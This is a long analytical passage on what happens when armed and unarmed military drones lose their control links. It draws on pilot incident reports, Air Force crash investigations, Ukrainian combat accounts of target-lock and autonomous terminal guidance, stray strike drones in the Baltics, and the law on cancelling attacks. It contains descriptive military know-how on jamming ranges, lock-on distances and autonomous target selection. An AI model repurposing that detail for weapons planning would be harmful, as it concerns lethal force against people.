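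The simulated strikes also differed from a lost link in what happened if the operator did nothing. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to choose to fire for an attack to start, whereas an operator who hesitates with a locked drone lets the attack go ahead. The delivery-drone experiment was closer to this, since the drone crashed if nobody chose an action. In the Belgian experiment, the next scenario began when the four seconds ran out, and Salatino and colleagues do not report how often participants failed to decide in time.

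## Pilots' reports and accident investigations

Crews who have lost the link to a real aircraft can describe the surprise, which is hard to produce in a laboratory. Some have told researchers what happened, and military boards have investigated crashes in which a lost link played a part. Nearly all of this evidence concerns larger drones, because people rarely write reports about lost FPV drones.

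### Ninety incidents

In *C2-Related Incidents Reported by UAS Pilots*, Hobbs, Cardoza and Null describe a study for NASA in which they met drone pilots in groups of two or three. They asked the pilots to recall hazardous situations and errors, and cases in which someone had corrected one. Researchers in the 1940s used this method, called the critical incident technique, to ask pilots about their mistakes, many of which turned out to reflect badly designed cockpits.

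The 23 pilots described 90 incidents. Sixty involved aircraft weighing between 2,000 and 15,000 pounds (about 0.9 to 6.8 tonnes), a range that includes the Predator and the Reaper. Another 17 involved aircraft under 400 pounds, and 13 involved aircraft over 15,000 pounds.

The pilots gave these reports from memory, and the researchers had no flight data to check them against. A pilot who misjudged a scene after an outage and never found out could not have reported the mistake. According to Hobbs's later talk, *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, the study included only reports that could be made public, so it would probably not include an attack interrupted by a lost link.

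Even a very short interruption can trigger the preset behaviour. One pilot was flying a small aircraft about 90 kilometres from the antenna when it passed a mountain peak, lost its signal for about a second and went into its emergency mode. The pilot had programmed the right mode, and thought that a wrong one could have led to the loss of the aircraft. By contrast, the pilot who set the timer to run for almost the whole mission was flying over the pole, where the satellite link was so poor that the original 30-minute limit kept expiring.

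Delaying the preset behaviour has its own risks. In one case, a large aircraft was circling under satellite control, and its pilot had programmed "lost link okay" for three hours, which apparently told the system not to react to an outage. The link then failed and was still down when a second pilot arrived to take over. The second pilot was reluctant to accept the aircraft because "I have no idea where it's at or what it is doing", but eventually did. Another control station with a direct line of sight then regained control. The aircraft may well have been circling all along, but the relief pilot had no way to confirm that. A briefing from the outgoing crew normally makes a planned handover safer, but here it could only cover what was known before the link failed.

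A handover can also expose a mistake. In another account, a crew programmed a sound lost-link procedure at the start of a flight but did not update it. If the link had failed later, the procedure would have sent the aircraft into high ground on the way to its next waypoint. The next crew found the error when it took over, and the link never failed.

### Gaining control by accident

Several pilots or their colleagues took control of an aircraft without meaning to. One pilot was preparing to take over an aircraft from another station and first turned the directional antenna towards it to receive its picture over the downlink. The transmitters at the pilot's own station were on by mistake, so this also gave the pilot control. The Predator crew of 2016 likewise commanded an aircraft without realising it, because they believed their commands were no longer getting through.

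Hobbs and colleagues also heard about a backup operator who skipped some checklist steps while setting up a second station for a small aircraft on its launcher. The operator meant the station only to receive, but it was transmitting. The aircraft's engine went to full throttle and its control surfaces began to move while people were working around the launcher.

In a third case, from Hobbs's talk, the first control station had the engine at idle and the parking brake on, while the second was set to 80 percent power with the brake off. When control passed to the second station, the aircraft jumped its chocks. These accounts strengthen the case for a console that compares its own settings with the aircraft's before it transmits anything.

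Interference can show a pilot the wrong video rather than no video. One pilot described approaching to land with a weak signal when a maintenance worker switched on another aircraft nearby. The pilot's screen then showed the view from that aircraft, which was on the ground. This may be worse than a frozen frame, because the video is live and moves normally.

The control link usually carries the pilot's voice as well, since the pilot talks to air traffic control through a radio aboard the drone. One pilot explained that, because of the delay over a satellite, the gap in the conversation has sometimes closed by the time the transmission starts, so the pilot talks over another aircraft. If the link fails, the pilot also loses the radio. Hobbs reports that one crew had no telephone number for air traffic control when this happened and took a few minutes to find one. Such a search would add to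 the time that controllers in the simulation by Thompson and colleagues needed to enter the drone's new route.

Backup equipment does not always keep a control station running when the power fails. At one base, the power company cut a power line, and all the aircraft lost their links. The control station's batteries could last up to 18 minutes, but they ran out before the generators were running.

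Hobbs and colleagues point out that a remote pilot can break the control link with a wrong setting, whereas pilots of crewed aircraft do not generally damage their control cables by what they do in the cockpit. The incidents contributed to a set of 160 design guidelines. These include providing a lost-link alarm with a sound used for nothing else, and a control that lets the pilot set how long an outage must last before the preset response begins.

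### How often drones crash, and why

According to Hobbs, the US Air Force lost 4.0 Reapers per 100,000 flight hours in 2015, compared with 0.41 crewed aircraft. The US Army reported 49.3 accidents per 100,000 hours for drones and 4.4 for crewed aircraft, but acknowledged that units may underreport drone accidents. Hobbs considers figures for destroyed aircraft more reliable because services are less likely to leave out such losses or define them differently.

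Human factors are widely reported to have contributed to 60.2 percent of military drone mishaps. Adams (2005) traces this figure to a U.S. Air Force study completed in March 2005, *U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mishaps*, which found human factors in 133 of 221 mishaps in the Air Force, Army, Navy and Marine Corps from 1994 to 2003. Other estimates were lower. The Defense Department's 2003 reliability study put human error at 17 percent, and further studies put it between 34 and 51 percent.

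Much of this spread probably comes from what the analysts counted. The Air Force study used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has four levels: the operator's own acts, the conditions that made those acts more likely, supervision, and decisions by the wider organisation. Analysts read the accident reports and decide which categories apply, so the result depends partly on their judgement and on how fully the original investigators looked into human causes. HFACS rests on a theory that mishaps follow recurring patterns, and Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, later used it to look for such patterns in 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents.

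The Predator crash of April 2015 shows how the coding could work. The pilot's use of the default frequency would count as an operator's act. The crew did not know that the transmitter was weak, which could count as a condition that made the accident more likely. Two other terminals were on a similar frequency, which might count as poor supervision. The weak transmitter itself was a technical fault. An analyst could therefore include this crash among those with human factors even though equipment also failed, so the 60.2 percent is not the share of crashes that pilots caused.

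It also doesn't show how often a lost link was involved, and neither do the Air Force's published totals. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) reports 271 drone mishaps in the service's three most serious classes from fiscal 2011 to 2017, with between 30 and 49 a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025) reports that from fiscal 2015 to 2021, the Reaper alone averaged 7.2 mishaps a year in the most serious class and nearly 4.6 destroyed aircraft. These classes depend largely on the cost of the damage, so the totals leave out outages in which the drone circles unharmed until the signal returns.

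Anyone who counted lost links would have to decide how to treat those caused by another failure. In June 2015, leaking fuel caught fire in a Predator's engine compartment and damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls. The crew's last data showed an uncontrolled turn, a stopped engine and a "LOSS OF DATA" warning. The U.S. Air Force gave the fuel leak as the cause. The fire also prevented the aircraft from flying its preset lost-link route, so restoring the signal would not have saved it.

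In September 2017, by contrast, the board named the lost link as the cause of a Predator crash because it had no evidence of an earlier cause. A simple tally would still group this crash with the fire. The Predator had been flying for about 16 hours, and the link failed about a minute after a new crew took over, according to Air Force Times' *Predator drone crashed after signal loss, report says* (2019). The U.S. Air Force found insufficient evidence of any substantial contributing factor, and the investigators had no wreckage to examine, so the timing alone is not enough to blame the change of crew.

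### A mistake made before the outage

In June 2021 a Reaper crashed during takeoff in the region covered by US Central Command. AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, published a short summary of the investigation.

*Normal control.* The aircraft was accelerating along the runway and pulling to the left. The pilot was steering it back towards the centre line.

Someone powered up another aircraft close to the Reaper's ground antenna, and the interference cut the downlink. The pilot's correction also ended, so the aircraft kept pulling to the left.

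During the outage, the Reaper's software continued the takeoff without the pilot, as it does when the aircraft is moving faster than 50 knots and no longer detects the uplink. The aircraft left the runway, hit a sign and caught fire, causing a loss of about $18 million. The link did not return in time for the last two phases.

The technical failure was the interference, followed by a preset response that did not correct the drift. The board president attributed the accident to the crew's failure to coordinate powering up one aircraft with the takeoff of another nearby. AFSOC's summary leaves one step unclear, because it reports only a lost downlink and the software would have taken over only if the uplink had also been lost.

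A drone pilot had described almost the same hazard to Hobbs and colleagues several years earlier. In that case, an aircraft switched on for maintenance interfered with one that was landing. The Reaper lost in Kuwait in September 2020 had also crashed after another crew began using its frequency. Better situation awareness during the outage would hardly have helped the pilot in 2021, who had no picture and no effective controls. The time to act was before takeoff, and the people who could have acted included those working on the other aircraft.

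### Drones that did not turn for home

In two cases the drone stayed in the air after losing its link, but flew somewhere its operators did not want it to go.

The first was an armed Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009. Controllers in the United States lost contact with the aircraft, which headed for the border with Tajikistan. Repeated attempts to regain control failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010), so the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram as a last resort. The fighter brought the Reaper down with a missile. U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) describes the fighter's action as "proactive measures" by a crewed aircraft, and reports that the Reaper hit a remote mountainside without injuring any civilians.

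In this case, the operators had normal control of the Reaper, then lost it for long enough that the Air Force sent a fighter. At least two things went wrong, as the link failed and the aircraft then kept to a course out of the country. The initial announcement gave few details, and more came out only when The New York Times drew on Pentagon documents that WikiLeaks had disclosed. The documents do not establish whether someone had loaded an unsuitable preset route or the aircraft had failed to follow a good one. The operators could not correct either problem without the uplink. Deciding to destroy the aircraft required only its position and direction, which could be tracked from outside. The human backup worked, but it depended on a fighter being within reach and the Reaper taking long enough to get to the border.

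On 2 August 2010, a Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone strayed towards Washington during a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. Its operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff, FlightGlobal reports. The drone should then have returned to base, but it turned northwest. It flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered the outer part of the restricted airspace around the capital, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*. The operators switched to a different ground control station, regained control and landed it at a nearby field. Nobody reported a conflict with another aircraft.

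The Navy found a software fault that had let the helicopter depart from its preset behaviour. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that the fault combined with an "unfortunate user action". The operators also fixed the problem by trying a second station. A crew that assumed the fault was in the aircraft might not have tried this.

While contact was lost, US commanders considered shooting the helicopter down. Agence France-Presse's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010) reports that Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who was in charge of air defence, called the dilemma unprecedented. The Air Force had already shot down one of its own drones less than a year before, but over remote mountains, whereas commanders near Washington had to consider where the wreckage might land. Waiting turned out to be right because the link came back, though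 the commanders could not have known that it would.

Accounts of this well-reported incident disagree even on the programmed response, which an operator needs to know during an outage. FlightGlobal says it was to return to base, and Flying says it was to land.

### A crew that regained the link and misread the aircraft

The fullest official account of a failed return of control since 2020 concerns an unarmed aircraft, an RQ-4B Global Hawk that crashed in North Dakota on 6 August 2021. One crew flew the mission and another was responsible for landing. The Air Force's Reapers also have separate launch and recovery crews, so an armed drone that returns by itself can go through a similar handover.

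The sequence below comes from Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, and the time of the crash from CHIRP's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation (Abridged)*. A "fix" is a set point that an aircraft passes on its way to the runway. A missed approach is the routine for abandoning a landing and coming round again.

| Phase | What the aircraft did | What the crews did |
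|---|---|---|
| Normal control | Flew a local mission | The mission crew was in control |
| Loss, about 6:16 a.m. | Began its programmed route home | The mission crew's workstation locked up |
| Outage | Stayed high, then began a missed approach | The mission pilot disconnected the ground station too late |
| Reconnection | Continued on the missed-approach route | The landing crew connected, but its pilot was slow to set up the workstation |
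| Return of control | Passed the final fix about 4,000 feet too high | The landing pilot changed the altitude instead of sending a new route |
| Crash, 7:27 a.m. | Overshot the base and hit a field 6.8 miles north of the runway | Neither the pilot nor the instructor had noticed the error in height |

The fault began in the workstation, not the radio connection, but it had the same effect as a lost signal because the mission pilot could no longer command the aircraft. The pilot was supposed to disconnect the ground station before the aircraft reached the first fix of its approach, but did so only when it passed the final one. Besides the technical failure, the board president pointed to the lack of a written procedure on sending the aircraft many requests for detailed status reports in a short time. The crew's own requests may therefore have helped to freeze the console.

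The human errors after reconnection closely fit the theory of mode confusion. The landing crew did not know that, after a missed approach, the aircraft needed a new route once it had passed the final fix for the second time. A command to change altitude might have been reasonable in another mode. The instructor shared the pilot's mistaken belief and so could not correct it, which suggests that a second person in the control station is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

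Time pressure explains less here than in the example of the locked drone. The whole sequence lasted 71 minutes. The landing crew handled only the last part, but they had a working link when the aircraft flew into the ground. A plain statement of the current mode and what the aircraft would do next might have been enough to prompt them to set a new route.

The board president named the landing pilot's choice of commands and the instructor's failure to step in as the causes, and listed the workstation lockup and the mission pilot's late disconnection as significant contributors. This partly supports the scapegoat view, since the last two people involved received most of the blame for a problem that others and the equipment had started. However, the aircraft would still have accepted a new route, so they were not in the position of someone with four seconds to act and a button that did not work.

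### What stays out of the record

Investigators sometimes know little more than the crew did. Besides the Predator of September 2017, the Air Force presumed that two others had crashed in Afghanistan after losing their downlinks, one in July 2011 and one in May 2009. According to U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009), nobody had located the crash site of the 2009 aircraft. When a drone disappears, the last data received before the outage may be almost the only evidence. Boards look for a cause supported by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning one that is more likely than not, and in such cases they may be unable to meet even that standard.

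The Air Force also runs a separate safety investigation, whose privileged findings stay out of the public report. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Crash Caused by Faulty Engine Design* reports that this privilege hampered one public inquiry in 2019. Employees of the manufacturer and of an Air Force support centre could not assist the inquiry because they had already dealt with the safety board and seen privileged information. An engine fault caused that crash, but the same rule can keep technical details of a failed link out of the public account.

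The larger gap is that accident reports leave out the outages that ended well. A hundred crashes could follow a thousand lost links, which would mean crews and software cope 90% of the time, or a hundred thousand, which would mean they cope 99.9% of the time. The accident reports would be identical in both cases. Hobbs cites a rule of thumb that there are 600 minor events for each major accident, as a reason to collect reports of minor ones. Multiplying the 34 Reapers destroyed between fiscal 2009 and 2019 by 600 would not give a reliable count of lost links, because nobody has established that the ratio holds for them, and many of those aircraft crashed for other reasons.

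The pilots' accounts include recoveries, such as a new crew noticing an outdated route in time, but reports from 23 volunteers cannot show how often crews recover. Estimating that would require a log of every interruption on ordinary flights, including how long it lasted, what the drone did and how long the crew took to regain effective control. For armed flights, it would also require a record of whether the crew's picture of the people below was still accurate when the video returned, which a ground station cannot record by itself.

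## Combat evidence on drones that continue after the signal is lost

Unlike accident reports, combat evidence from Ukraine is biased towards success, because armies and manufacturers mainly publicise attacks that worked. It is still the best available evidence on crews who mark a target, lose the video feed and leave the drone to finish the attack.

### How jamming became routine

Jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment. By 2024 soldiers had them in ordinary trenches and vehicles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Reuters: Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems to help its drones hit targets*. In November 2025, when each side was building several million drones a year, the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) called jamming ubiquitous at the front.

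Armies responded to jamming mainly by replacing the radio link with a fibre-optic cable, which jammers don't affect, or by adding terminal guidance so that a drone could finish its attack without a link. Terminal guidance spread slowly. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the Russian and Ukrainian armies having difficulties with such drones in 2024 and early 2025 and expanding their use of fibre instead. Russia's Lancet loitering munition reportedly had trouble with its target lock.

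By late 2025 Ukraine had dozens of guidance systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones. People in the industry, who have an interest in praising the guidance software, told Pavlov and Hunder that it often still needed improvement and that its performance depended on battlefield conditions. Trench Art, looking back at Jajcay's disappointment with FPV drones, therefore goes too far in arguing that terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem.

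### One attack with a target lock

C. J. Chivers of The New York Times described a 2025 attack in an article excerpted in the AI Incident Database. Russian jammers had already stopped two attempts on a warehouse in Borysivka. For the third, the pilot, Lipa, had a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. With the drone high above the village, Lipa used one of its cameras to find the eastern side of a building. Bober, the soldier sitting beside him, checked the picture and then a digital map, and agreed that this was the target. Lipa said "Locked in" and flicked a switch, and from then on the software flew the drone.

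The signal failed during the dive. *Ukranian Drones*, which reproduces more of the article, describes how the Bumblebee kept adjusting its heading and speed until it hit an outside wall and exploded. A second drone filmed the impact. Nobody could tell whether the explosion had hurt any soldiers, but Lipa expected the Russians to leave the position.

This was a fairly easy case for the crew because the building could not move, two people had agreed on it, and there was a map to check it against. But the crew could not tell who was inside from a picture of an outside wall.

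Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Ukrainian pilot's video, reportedly intercepted by Russian forces, in which the drone loses its signal several times early on. At 56 seconds, a message shows that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. By 62 seconds, it has locked on and the message has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". The final confirmation therefore took about six seconds, although the pilot may have been studying the object for longer. If the link had failed for good before the drone locked on, the software would have had no target to follow.

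Pilots can also lose the video and regain it before they choose a target. The VGI-9, a widely used guidance system described by CSIS, has a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while the signal is bad. If the video comes back, the pilot has to work out where the drone is and start looking for a target. This is one of the few ordinary combat situations in which an FPV pilot reconnects and regains control. The CSIS account gives no figures for how long the pilot takes to do this.

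### The last moment to change the outcome

If the uplink fails after the pilot has set the lock, the pilot can make no further decisions about the attack. If the link holds, a VGI-9 pilot can still shift the aim slightly, for example towards a tank's thinner armour. CSIS also states in its summary that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions, but for the VGI-9 it describes only small corrections, not a way to call off the attack.

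CSIS puts the signal delay for FPV pilots at two to three seconds, compared with the 0.2 seconds assumed in the earlier time budget. If that is the round-trip delay, the longest outage that still allows an abort falls from 6.8 seconds to between 4 and 5 seconds.

How long before impact the pilot makes the last decision depends on where the pilot locks on and where the link fails. Russian portable jammers cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around the equipment they protect, which a drone flying at 25 metres per second crosses in 8 to 12 seconds. A pilot who locks on from 1 km, the average CSIS gives for combat, and immediately loses the link has made the last decision 40 seconds before impact, long enough for a pedestrian to walk 56 metres. CSIS's profile of the Ukrainian manufacturer ZIR describes software that can operate alone from up to 3 km away, a distance that would take two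 minutes to fly at the same speed. Locking on from farther away makes the attack less vulnerable to jamming, but it also means the pilot's judgement about who is near the target is older when the drone arrives.

If the pilot has misidentified the object, nothing after the lock is likely to correct the mistake. ZIR's software sorts objects into types, including infantry, civilian cars, minivans and tanks, but a correct label of "minivan" doesn't show whether the passengers are soldiers or a family. Both armies also put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS reports that these decoys can fool both operators and recognition software, though it expects AI to get better at spotting them.

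The software may also influence which object it follows. Mex, a pilot in Ukraine's 58th brigade, told Pavlov and Hunder about hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away, which he could not have done without guidance. His system has been trained on vehicles such as motorcycles and cars, and he said if he sets his mark from 2 or 3 km away, the system adjusts to the car. This presumably corrects small aiming errors, but the system could also settle on the wrong one of two cars parked together, and the pilot would need a working downlink to notice. Mex's distances are longer than the 2 km that CSIS gives for the best conditions, so they may not be typical.

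A moving target is a bigger problem for the people around it than for the attack, because the drone can follow it. CSIS reports that the ZIR system can follow vehicles at up to 64 km/h and the VGI-9 at up to 80 km/h, though these figures probably come from the manufacturers. If a lorry is driving straight away at 36 km/h and a drone flying at 90 km/h locks on from 1 km behind, the drone catches up after 67 seconds, almost 670 metres down the road. The road around the lorry may have been empty when the pilot judged it, but the lorry could be outside a shop when the drone explodes.

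Soldiers have surrendered to drones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that in July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade attacked a trench near Kharkiv with an FPV drone and a ground robot, which then broadcast a demand to surrender. Seventeen Russians came out with their hands up, and another drone guided them to Ukrainian soldiers. The surrender worked because someone was watching and could hold back the next attack. A drone that has lost its link will keep following the outline of a soldier who raises both hands, unless someone has programmed it to recognise the gesture and break off. None of these accounts records a drone killing a surrendering soldier after losing its link, but the operator would probably not have seen it happen.

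### Drones that propose or choose targets

With a target lock, the pilot finds the object and the software follows it. The American-designed Hornet, which Ukraine flies against Russian supply lines, instead designates targets itself and the operator approves them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s newest drones don’t need Starlink*. The link can be poor for most of the flight as long as it works when the operator has to approve a target. The experiments on automation bias suggest that some operators will approve wrong targets, especially when the picture is bad and time is short. Euromaidan Press gives no figure for how often crews reject a proposed target.

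In a Swedish test in January 2026, a small drone flew over a test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. Amir (2026) reported the test in September in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* and pointed out that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. According to 24 Канал, the link stayed up throughout, and a pilot stood by but never had to step in. The test is therefore evidence that software can choose among objects on a range, but not that it can do so safely when nobody can stop it. BAE Systems Bofors did not mention the hit in its press release about the event.

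Russia's new version of the Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone, flies without a control link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* reports that Ukrainian interceptor drones shot one down over Zaporizhzhia in 2026, the first confirmed case. According to the Ukrainian account, it carries only a camera and a computer, which it uses to navigate, search for a target and make the final attack. It should be easy to confirm from wreckage that the drone has no antenna, but it is harder to establish how the software chooses a target, particularly because the drone carries a charge meant to destroy it when someone opens the cover. The company whose interceptors shot it down also has an interest in presenting it as a threat that jamming cannot stop.

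The evidence for Ukrainian drones hunting people without supervision is weaker still. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that in mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their own link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim.

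Some manufacturers have chosen a more cautious response to a lost link. In Nordic Defence Sector's *A dream come true*, the Danish company Nordic Wing says its Raptor drone destroys itself in the air if it can't find its target or loses its uplink for a prolonged period. A person also confirms the handover to terminal guidance. The protection depends on how long "prolonged" is, because a 30-second limit would have no effect if the link were lost during a 12-second dive.

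Whatever weapons rules call these systems, they differ for the operator in how early the last decision comes:

| System | Last human decision if the link then fails | Source of the description |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with target lock | Setting the lock | Pilots and manufacturers |
| Hornet | Approving a target the drone has designated | Euromaidan Press |
| Raptor | Confirming the handover, though the drone may later destroy itself | Manufacturer |
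| Swedish test drone | Setting the search area and starting the mission | Amir and 24 Канал |
| AI version of the Molniya | Launching the drone | Ukrainian officials |

### Staying connected by fibre

A fibre-optic drone receives commands and sends video through a thin glass cable that unrolls behind it. Jamming does not affect the cable, so the operator can normally see the target and steer away from it until impact. If someone steps into view three seconds before impact, a quick pilot may still be able to turn the drone aside. The video also continues until the explosion, so the unit can check it afterwards.

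A fibre-optic drone becomes inoperable if its cable is cut, and it cannot carry as heavy a payload as a radio-controlled drone. Terminal guidance may also be cheaper than fibre. When the cable is cut, a fibre drone without backup guidance will usually crash short of the target. Armies count this as a failure, but it is probably safer for bystanders than a jammed drone with a target lock, which can still complete the attack.

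The Institute for the Study of War reported in October 2025 that Russian fibre-optic drones could relay signals for other drones up to 60 km away. Only the relay drone is on a cable, so the operator of the second drone still depends on radio for part of the distance. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence minister on electronic warfare, expects a fibre-optic Molniya next, which Russia is already testing. It would restore operator control, which this type of drone had recently lost.

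A fibre-optic cable prevents most lost links but does not improve the judgement of the operator, who can still mistake a farmer's van for a military one even with a perfect picture.

### Armed drones that went astray

Since August 2025, Ukrainian long-range attack drones have repeatedly come down in the Baltic states. Unlike FPV drones, they follow preplanned routes, often with more than 1,000 points, through a belt of Russian jamming about 60 km wide. Interference there can give a drone a false position without affecting its control link. Ukrainian officials declined to tell CSIS how crews keep in contact with one type of these drones during its final approach, so it is unclear whether any of the stray drones had an operator who could have corrected its course.

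A drone left a crater in Estonia's Tartu County in August 2025. The head of the country's security service suggested, based on very preliminary data, that Russian interference with satellite navigation had diverted it (*Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War*, The War Zone, 2025). On 25 March 2026, another drone hit the chimney of a power station at Auvere, also in Estonia, without interrupting the electricity supply. Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński think it may have been meant for the Russian port of Ust-Luga (*The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*).

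The case with the largest political consequences occurred on 7 May 2026, when drones hit an oil storage site at Rezekne in Latvia, about 40 km from the Russian border, and damaged four empty tanks, according to Chronicle.lu's *2 drones from Russia crash in Latvia, damage oil storage facility* (2026). Reuters' *Latvian defence minister resigns after Ukrainian drones hit oil tanks* (2026) reports that the prime minister complained that anti-drone systems had not arrived fast enough, and that the defence minister resigned three days after the strike. The affair eventually brought down the government, according to Hallam's *Latvia scrambles NATO jets in latest Baltic drone alert* (2026).

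Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian. He blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting" them, according to C4ISRNET's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026). This explanation suits Kyiv, which would otherwise have to admit to a planning or technical error. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, was more cautious about the drones that reached Estonia, listing route-setting mistakes, technical faults, jamming and damage from Russian air defences as possible causes. He had no confirmed explanation for one that arrived on 11 November 2026 after crossing Lithuania and Latvia.

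In Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), Herem counts 39 Ukrainian drones in Estonian airspace, six of which fell on Estonian territory. Ukraine sent thousands of drones against nearby Russian targets in the same period. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, the 39 are about 2 percent of them. The true share of strays is probably higher, because the count leaves out drones that strayed elsewhere and Estonian radar detects objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

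Estonia's defence ministry advised Kyiv to consider detonating stray drones remotely, Brussels Signal (2026) reports. For that to work, someone would have to notice the error while the drone still had a working uplink, and know what was underneath it. On 19 May 2026, a drone was instead stopped from outside, as one was over Afghanistan in 2009. A Romanian F-16 shot it down over Estonia amid heavy Russian jamming and false navigation signals, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026). The jets happened to be in the air already on a training flight.

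### Outages that cut off many crews at once

During the Starlink failure of July 2025, only crews that had not yet launched their drones could wait. One commander postponed several missions, according to Polskie Radio. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025) quotes Brovdi's posts about missions without video, but the posts do not give the number of drones that were in flight, lost or still on course for a target.

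Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose OCHI system gathers video from thousands of drone crews, told Hunder that without the internet the ability to conduct combat operations is "practically gone". Brovdi's account of missions that continued suggests otherwise. Dmitriev may have been thinking mainly of headquarters that direct units through shared video. They would lose their view even while a pilot with a direct radio link kept flying.

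Starlink went down again along the whole front at 7:28 one morning in September 2025 and began to recover about half an hour later, according to The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations*. The outage lasted longer than most FPV drone flights.

The cut-off of Russian terminals in February 2026 lasted more than a few hours. Euromaidan Press links it to a large increase in Ukrainian attacks on Russian supply lines over the following months. The timing fits, but Ukraine was also fielding more drones with onboard guidance, and an outlet sympathetic to one side is a weak source for separating the two effects. Russia has since deployed jammers against Starlink along some supply routes. Beskrestnov estimates that one such system could affect about 20 square kilometres, enough to cut off several satellite-linked drones at once.

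### Published hit rates

Most published success rates come from officials or operators, and few come with an explanation of how anyone counted:

| Drones | Success rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drones, new pilots | As low as 10% | Ukrainian official, 2024 |
| FPV drones, most units | 30–50% | Same official |
| FPV drones with AI | Around 80% | The official's prediction |
| Small, cheap FPV drones, most missions | 10–15% | Operators interviewed by CSIS |
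| FPV drones, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Same operators |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | CSIS's summary, without attribution |
| Drones from Schmidt's venture | Over 70% | New York Times report, summarised by DroneXL (2026) |

The low figures are more credible because operators and officials gain little by admitting that most of their drones miss. The 70–80 percent figure is harder to judge because CSIS interviewed both military officials and manufacturers and does not say in its summary which of them supplied it. That figure is also close to what the official had predicted in 2024. The figure for Schmidt's drones covers only one supplier, so it does not describe guided drones in general.

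CSIS's summary adds that guided attacks need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These drone counts follow from the success rates, so they are not separate evidence and would be wrong if the rates were wrong. At a success rate of 10 to 15 percent, a unit needs about seven to ten drones on average for one hit, and at 70 to 80 percent it needs fewer than two. The summary also describes guided attacks as three to four times more likely to succeed, but its own figures, a rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, imply an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times.

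The hit rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose that 30 of 100 drones are lost before the pilot can set a lock, and three-quarters of the remaining 70 hit their targets. A manufacturer could truthfully report 75 percent for its guidance system, while the unit that launched all 100 would record about 53 percent. Definitions of a hit vary too. CSIS's profile of ZIR gives a precision of about 90 centimetres. Elsewhere in the study, operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", within which the drone is likely to hit some part of a tank or trench.

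All these rates measure how often the drone reached the object someone had marked. A strike on an inflatable tank, or on a civilian car that the pilot mistook for a military vehicle, could count as a success. The figures therefore can't show whether terminal guidance has made mistaken strikes more or less common. It might have reduced them by sparing pilots from steering with a poor video feed, or increased them by completing attacks that jamming would have stopped.

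Released footage doesn't fill the gap in the evidence, because units have little reason to publish misses. CSIS warns that videos of successful strikes give a misleading impression of how drone missions usually go. Recordings of locked-on attacks also depend heavily on a second drone, as at Borysivka, and not every crew has one. A Ukrainian operator quoted in ArmyInform's *They stopped the exercise three times* (2026) said that crews sometimes "operate blindly", apparently meaning without a reconnaissance drone.

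Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a data link may leave few operator logs and little video, so investigators have trouble checking whether an attack was lawful. After a strike on the wrong car, the crew may have only the last video frame received before the signal failed. The people who find the wreck may not be able to tell whether the pilot marked that car or the software drifted onto it.

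## What weapons rules require when communications fail

The law of war applies to every armed drone used in a conflict, whoever built it. The US Department of Defense also has a policy on autonomy in its own weapons, and governments have been discussing an international agreement in Geneva for more than ten years. The US policy used to include a specific rule for lost communications, but the department dropped it when it rewrote the policy in 2023.

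### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to take precautions to protect civilians. Before an attack, they must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. During the attack, they must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Defense Department policy also requires anyone operating an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to follow the law of war.

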